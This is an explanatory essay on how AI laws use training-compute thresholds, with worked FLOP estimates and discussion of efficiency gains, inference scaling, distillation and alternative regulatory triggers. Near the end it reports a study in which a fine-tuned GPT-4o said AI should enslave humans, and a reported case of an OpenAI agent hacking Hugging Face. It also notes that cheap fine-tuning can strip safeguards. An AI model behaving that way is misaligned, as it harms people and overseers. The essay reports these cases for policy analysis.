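### Why laws count operations

Models trained with more computing power usually predict text better, and models that predict text better usually do better at other tasks. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase if the developer enlarges the model and the data to match. Developers can therefore forecast a model's error before training it. But the error is an average over all kinds of text, so nobody can tell from it when a model will be capable of a specific task, such as breaking into a bank's computer systems.

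Lawmakers still use training compute as a rough sign of capability. The table lists the current thresholds, which come from guidelines by the European Commission (2025), AGORA's copy of the Californian statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

| Law | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
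| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Also notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
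| New York, from January 1, 2027 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents |

In both states, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the higher threshold or is expected to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

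### Six operations per parameter per token

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of data. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the model. For each parameter, it needs one multiplication and one addition to pass the error back to the layer before, and another of each to work out how the parameter should change. That adds four operations, for a total of six. With N parameters and D training tokens, the compute is:

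C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A model with 405 billion parameters and the same data needs about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well above that threshold. Neither model reaches the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The larger one would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach it.

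A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In one of the Commission's own examples, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while a model six times as large stays below it with 3.3 trillion. For mixture-of-experts models, N is the number of parameters used for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token would need only 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than the 70-billion-parameter model.

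The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a run that used 10.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and exceeded the threshold. All three laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The EU also counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters that the developer builds on, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by starting with a trained model.

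### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take an eighth as much two years later, or 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and would fall below the EU's threshold within another three months.

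Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone setting a threshold.

| Halving time | Compute still needed after two years | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to shrink to 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1/28 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1/8 | 27 months |
| 14 months | about 1/3 | 47 months |

Small developers may not benefit fully from this progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the gain over this period came from changes that help larger models more, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By their account, small models improved much more slowly. Both studies cover progress up to 2023, before reinforcement learning produced the current reasoning models, so today's rate could be quite different.

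### More computing at the time of use

A user can get more out of a finished model by using more computing power for inference, which means running the model. The model can then reason longer before it answers, or try a problem many times. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an open-weight model a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt per bug, while the same model given 250 attempts per bug fixed 56 percent at least once.

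If attempts are independent, a model with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 60. Running a model takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so if the 70-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 60 attempts take about 8.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. One modern chip can do that in a few minutes.

Extra attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one worked. A programmer can run every proposed fix through automatic tests, but somebody making a pathogen would have to test 60 protocols in a laboratory. Repeated attempts therefore probably add more to the risk of cyberattacks than to the risk of biological ones.

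As Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, the thresholds don't account for any of this. Ansari suggests that an ability might need 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go, but only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that uses more computing when it answers. The hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. Ansari also notes that software around a model, such as tools and a lasting memory, can turn a modest model into a capable agent.

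Regulators could control inference directly, for example through the companies that host models. Of the 20 methods that Ansari reviews, 15 build on technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation gives a developer much of the benefit of training that somebody else paid for. The developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher), collects the answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model (the student) to predict them token by token. The answers contain worked solutions that the student would rarely have produced by itself. A developer that has the teacher's parameters can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which provides more information than the chosen tokens alone.

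The Chinese developer DeepSeek documented the effect in January 2025, using its reasoning model R1 as the teacher. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples. The student model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition for schools. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, the model solved only 47 percent.

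If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or about 1/13,000 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The base model's original training took far more but was also below the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines count the computing used to generate non-public training answers, including answers the developer throws away. They leave out the much larger amount used to train the teacher model.

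The New York State Legislature first passed a version of its law that covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The legislature dropped that clause when it rewrote the law in 2026. The clause would have missed a job the size of DeepSeek's fine-tuning, which might cost one or two thousand dollars in rented chips, unless the cost of the base model counted too.

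### Accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to copy American models.

Anthropic's logs are good evidence that somebody sent those requests. The claim about who sent them is harder to assess because it relies on internet addresses, account details and similar clues that outsiders can't check. Nobody can tell from the logs whether a company trained a model on the answers, or how much weaker the model would be without them. But the volume is large enough to matter. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, several times what DeepSeek's student models apparently needed.

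Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude fits the accusation against Moonshot, but a model can also pick up another model's style from text posted online. DeepSeek gave that explanation for its own earlier work in the 2025 journal version of its R1 paper, where it acknowledged that its web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models and said it had not added such material deliberately.

American developers stand to benefit from the accusation because it supports the case for tighter controls on their competitors. Large-scale distillation is still plausible because the method is cheap and effective. It remains unknown how much of any particular Chinese model's ability comes from distillation.

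### A threshold as a first filter

A defender of compute thresholds can accept all three problems, because the threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Other methods can then establish which are dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes this view, treating limits on compute, capability and risk as having separate functions, so that none can replace another. Even Ansari, who denies that training compute determines capability at the frontier, considers thresholds useful for an initial screening.

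Regulators need some way to narrow down which models they examine. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Compute is convenient for this purpose because a developer can work out from the planned parameters and tokens whether a law will apply before it trains anything. Outsiders can check the compute figure against the number of chips.

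Defenders add that lawmakers can revise the threshold. This is harder than it sounds, because whether to raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers build bigger ones. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that experts and governments had urged an update. But if the law is meant to catch a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, and it would then also cover more and more ordinary models.

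California chose to focus its statute on frontier models, but acknowledged in it that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Politics also slows revision. California legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Instead, a state department will send legislators recommendations once a year, starting by January 2027. The European Commission had not committed to changing its threshold when Bertuzzi wrote. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, so the American thresholds may not last.

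### Tests, company size and rules on use

Testing a finished model measures what it can do, which is what a safety rule is about, more directly than measuring its training inputs. A test can catch a distilled or unusually efficiently trained model regardless of how much compute went into it. Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

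A test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a tester gets a model to break into a secure system, the model can do it. If the tester fails, someone with 250 attempts, better tools or extra fine-tuning may still succeed. Testing also can't begin until the model exists, and by then a thief could steal it.

Another option is to regulate the developer, which Leicht favours partly because a company that fears losing a race may launch an unsafe product and accept the penalty. A company-wide rule can cover security, safety procedures and models used only in-house. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would apply to anyone who has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

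Spending is probably a better trigger than revenue, because a start-up with rich investors can train a powerful model before it sells anything. New York, however, replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of California's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the compute thresholds. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and avoid most of the requirements. A company with $10 billion in revenue could avoid all the requirements by keeping every model under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, however capable the models were. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape the law, advises against relying on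 compute alone and also urges caution about general thresholds based on the developer.

Critics of both approaches would regulate how people use AI. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare a heavy Ford pickup that an experienced driver takes slowly through town with a small Fiat that a teenager drives at 90 miles an hour. The Fiat is more dangerous, and a small model used in a hospital can similarly do more harm than a large one used in a laboratory.

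Frazier and Reddie still want to examine one input, the training data. A model trained on English-language records from North American hospitals may do badly in a rural African clinic, and a good record of the data would reveal the mismatch. They also accept that high compute could trigger closer scrutiny. Their approach works well for hospitals and employers, which have to account for what they do, but it is much weaker against a criminal who downloads a model without disclosing why.

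### A lawful record and a harmful model

A developer could license and document every virology textbook and hacking manual in its training set, and the model would still learn dangerous things from them. Filtering out such material does more to limit what the model learns, but the model can still use information that somebody puts in the prompt.

Even a complete list of the training data may not reveal how a model will behave. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 percent of selected questions unrelated to code. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. An inspector who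 read both datasets beforehand would have had little reason to expect such different models.

Other people can also change a model after its developer finishes the record. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards uses a tiny fraction of that.

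Some harm depends on decisions that have little to do with training. Stan reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Licences for every document in the agent's training set would have given no warning of the attack. The damage an agent can do also depends on the tools and network access people give it.
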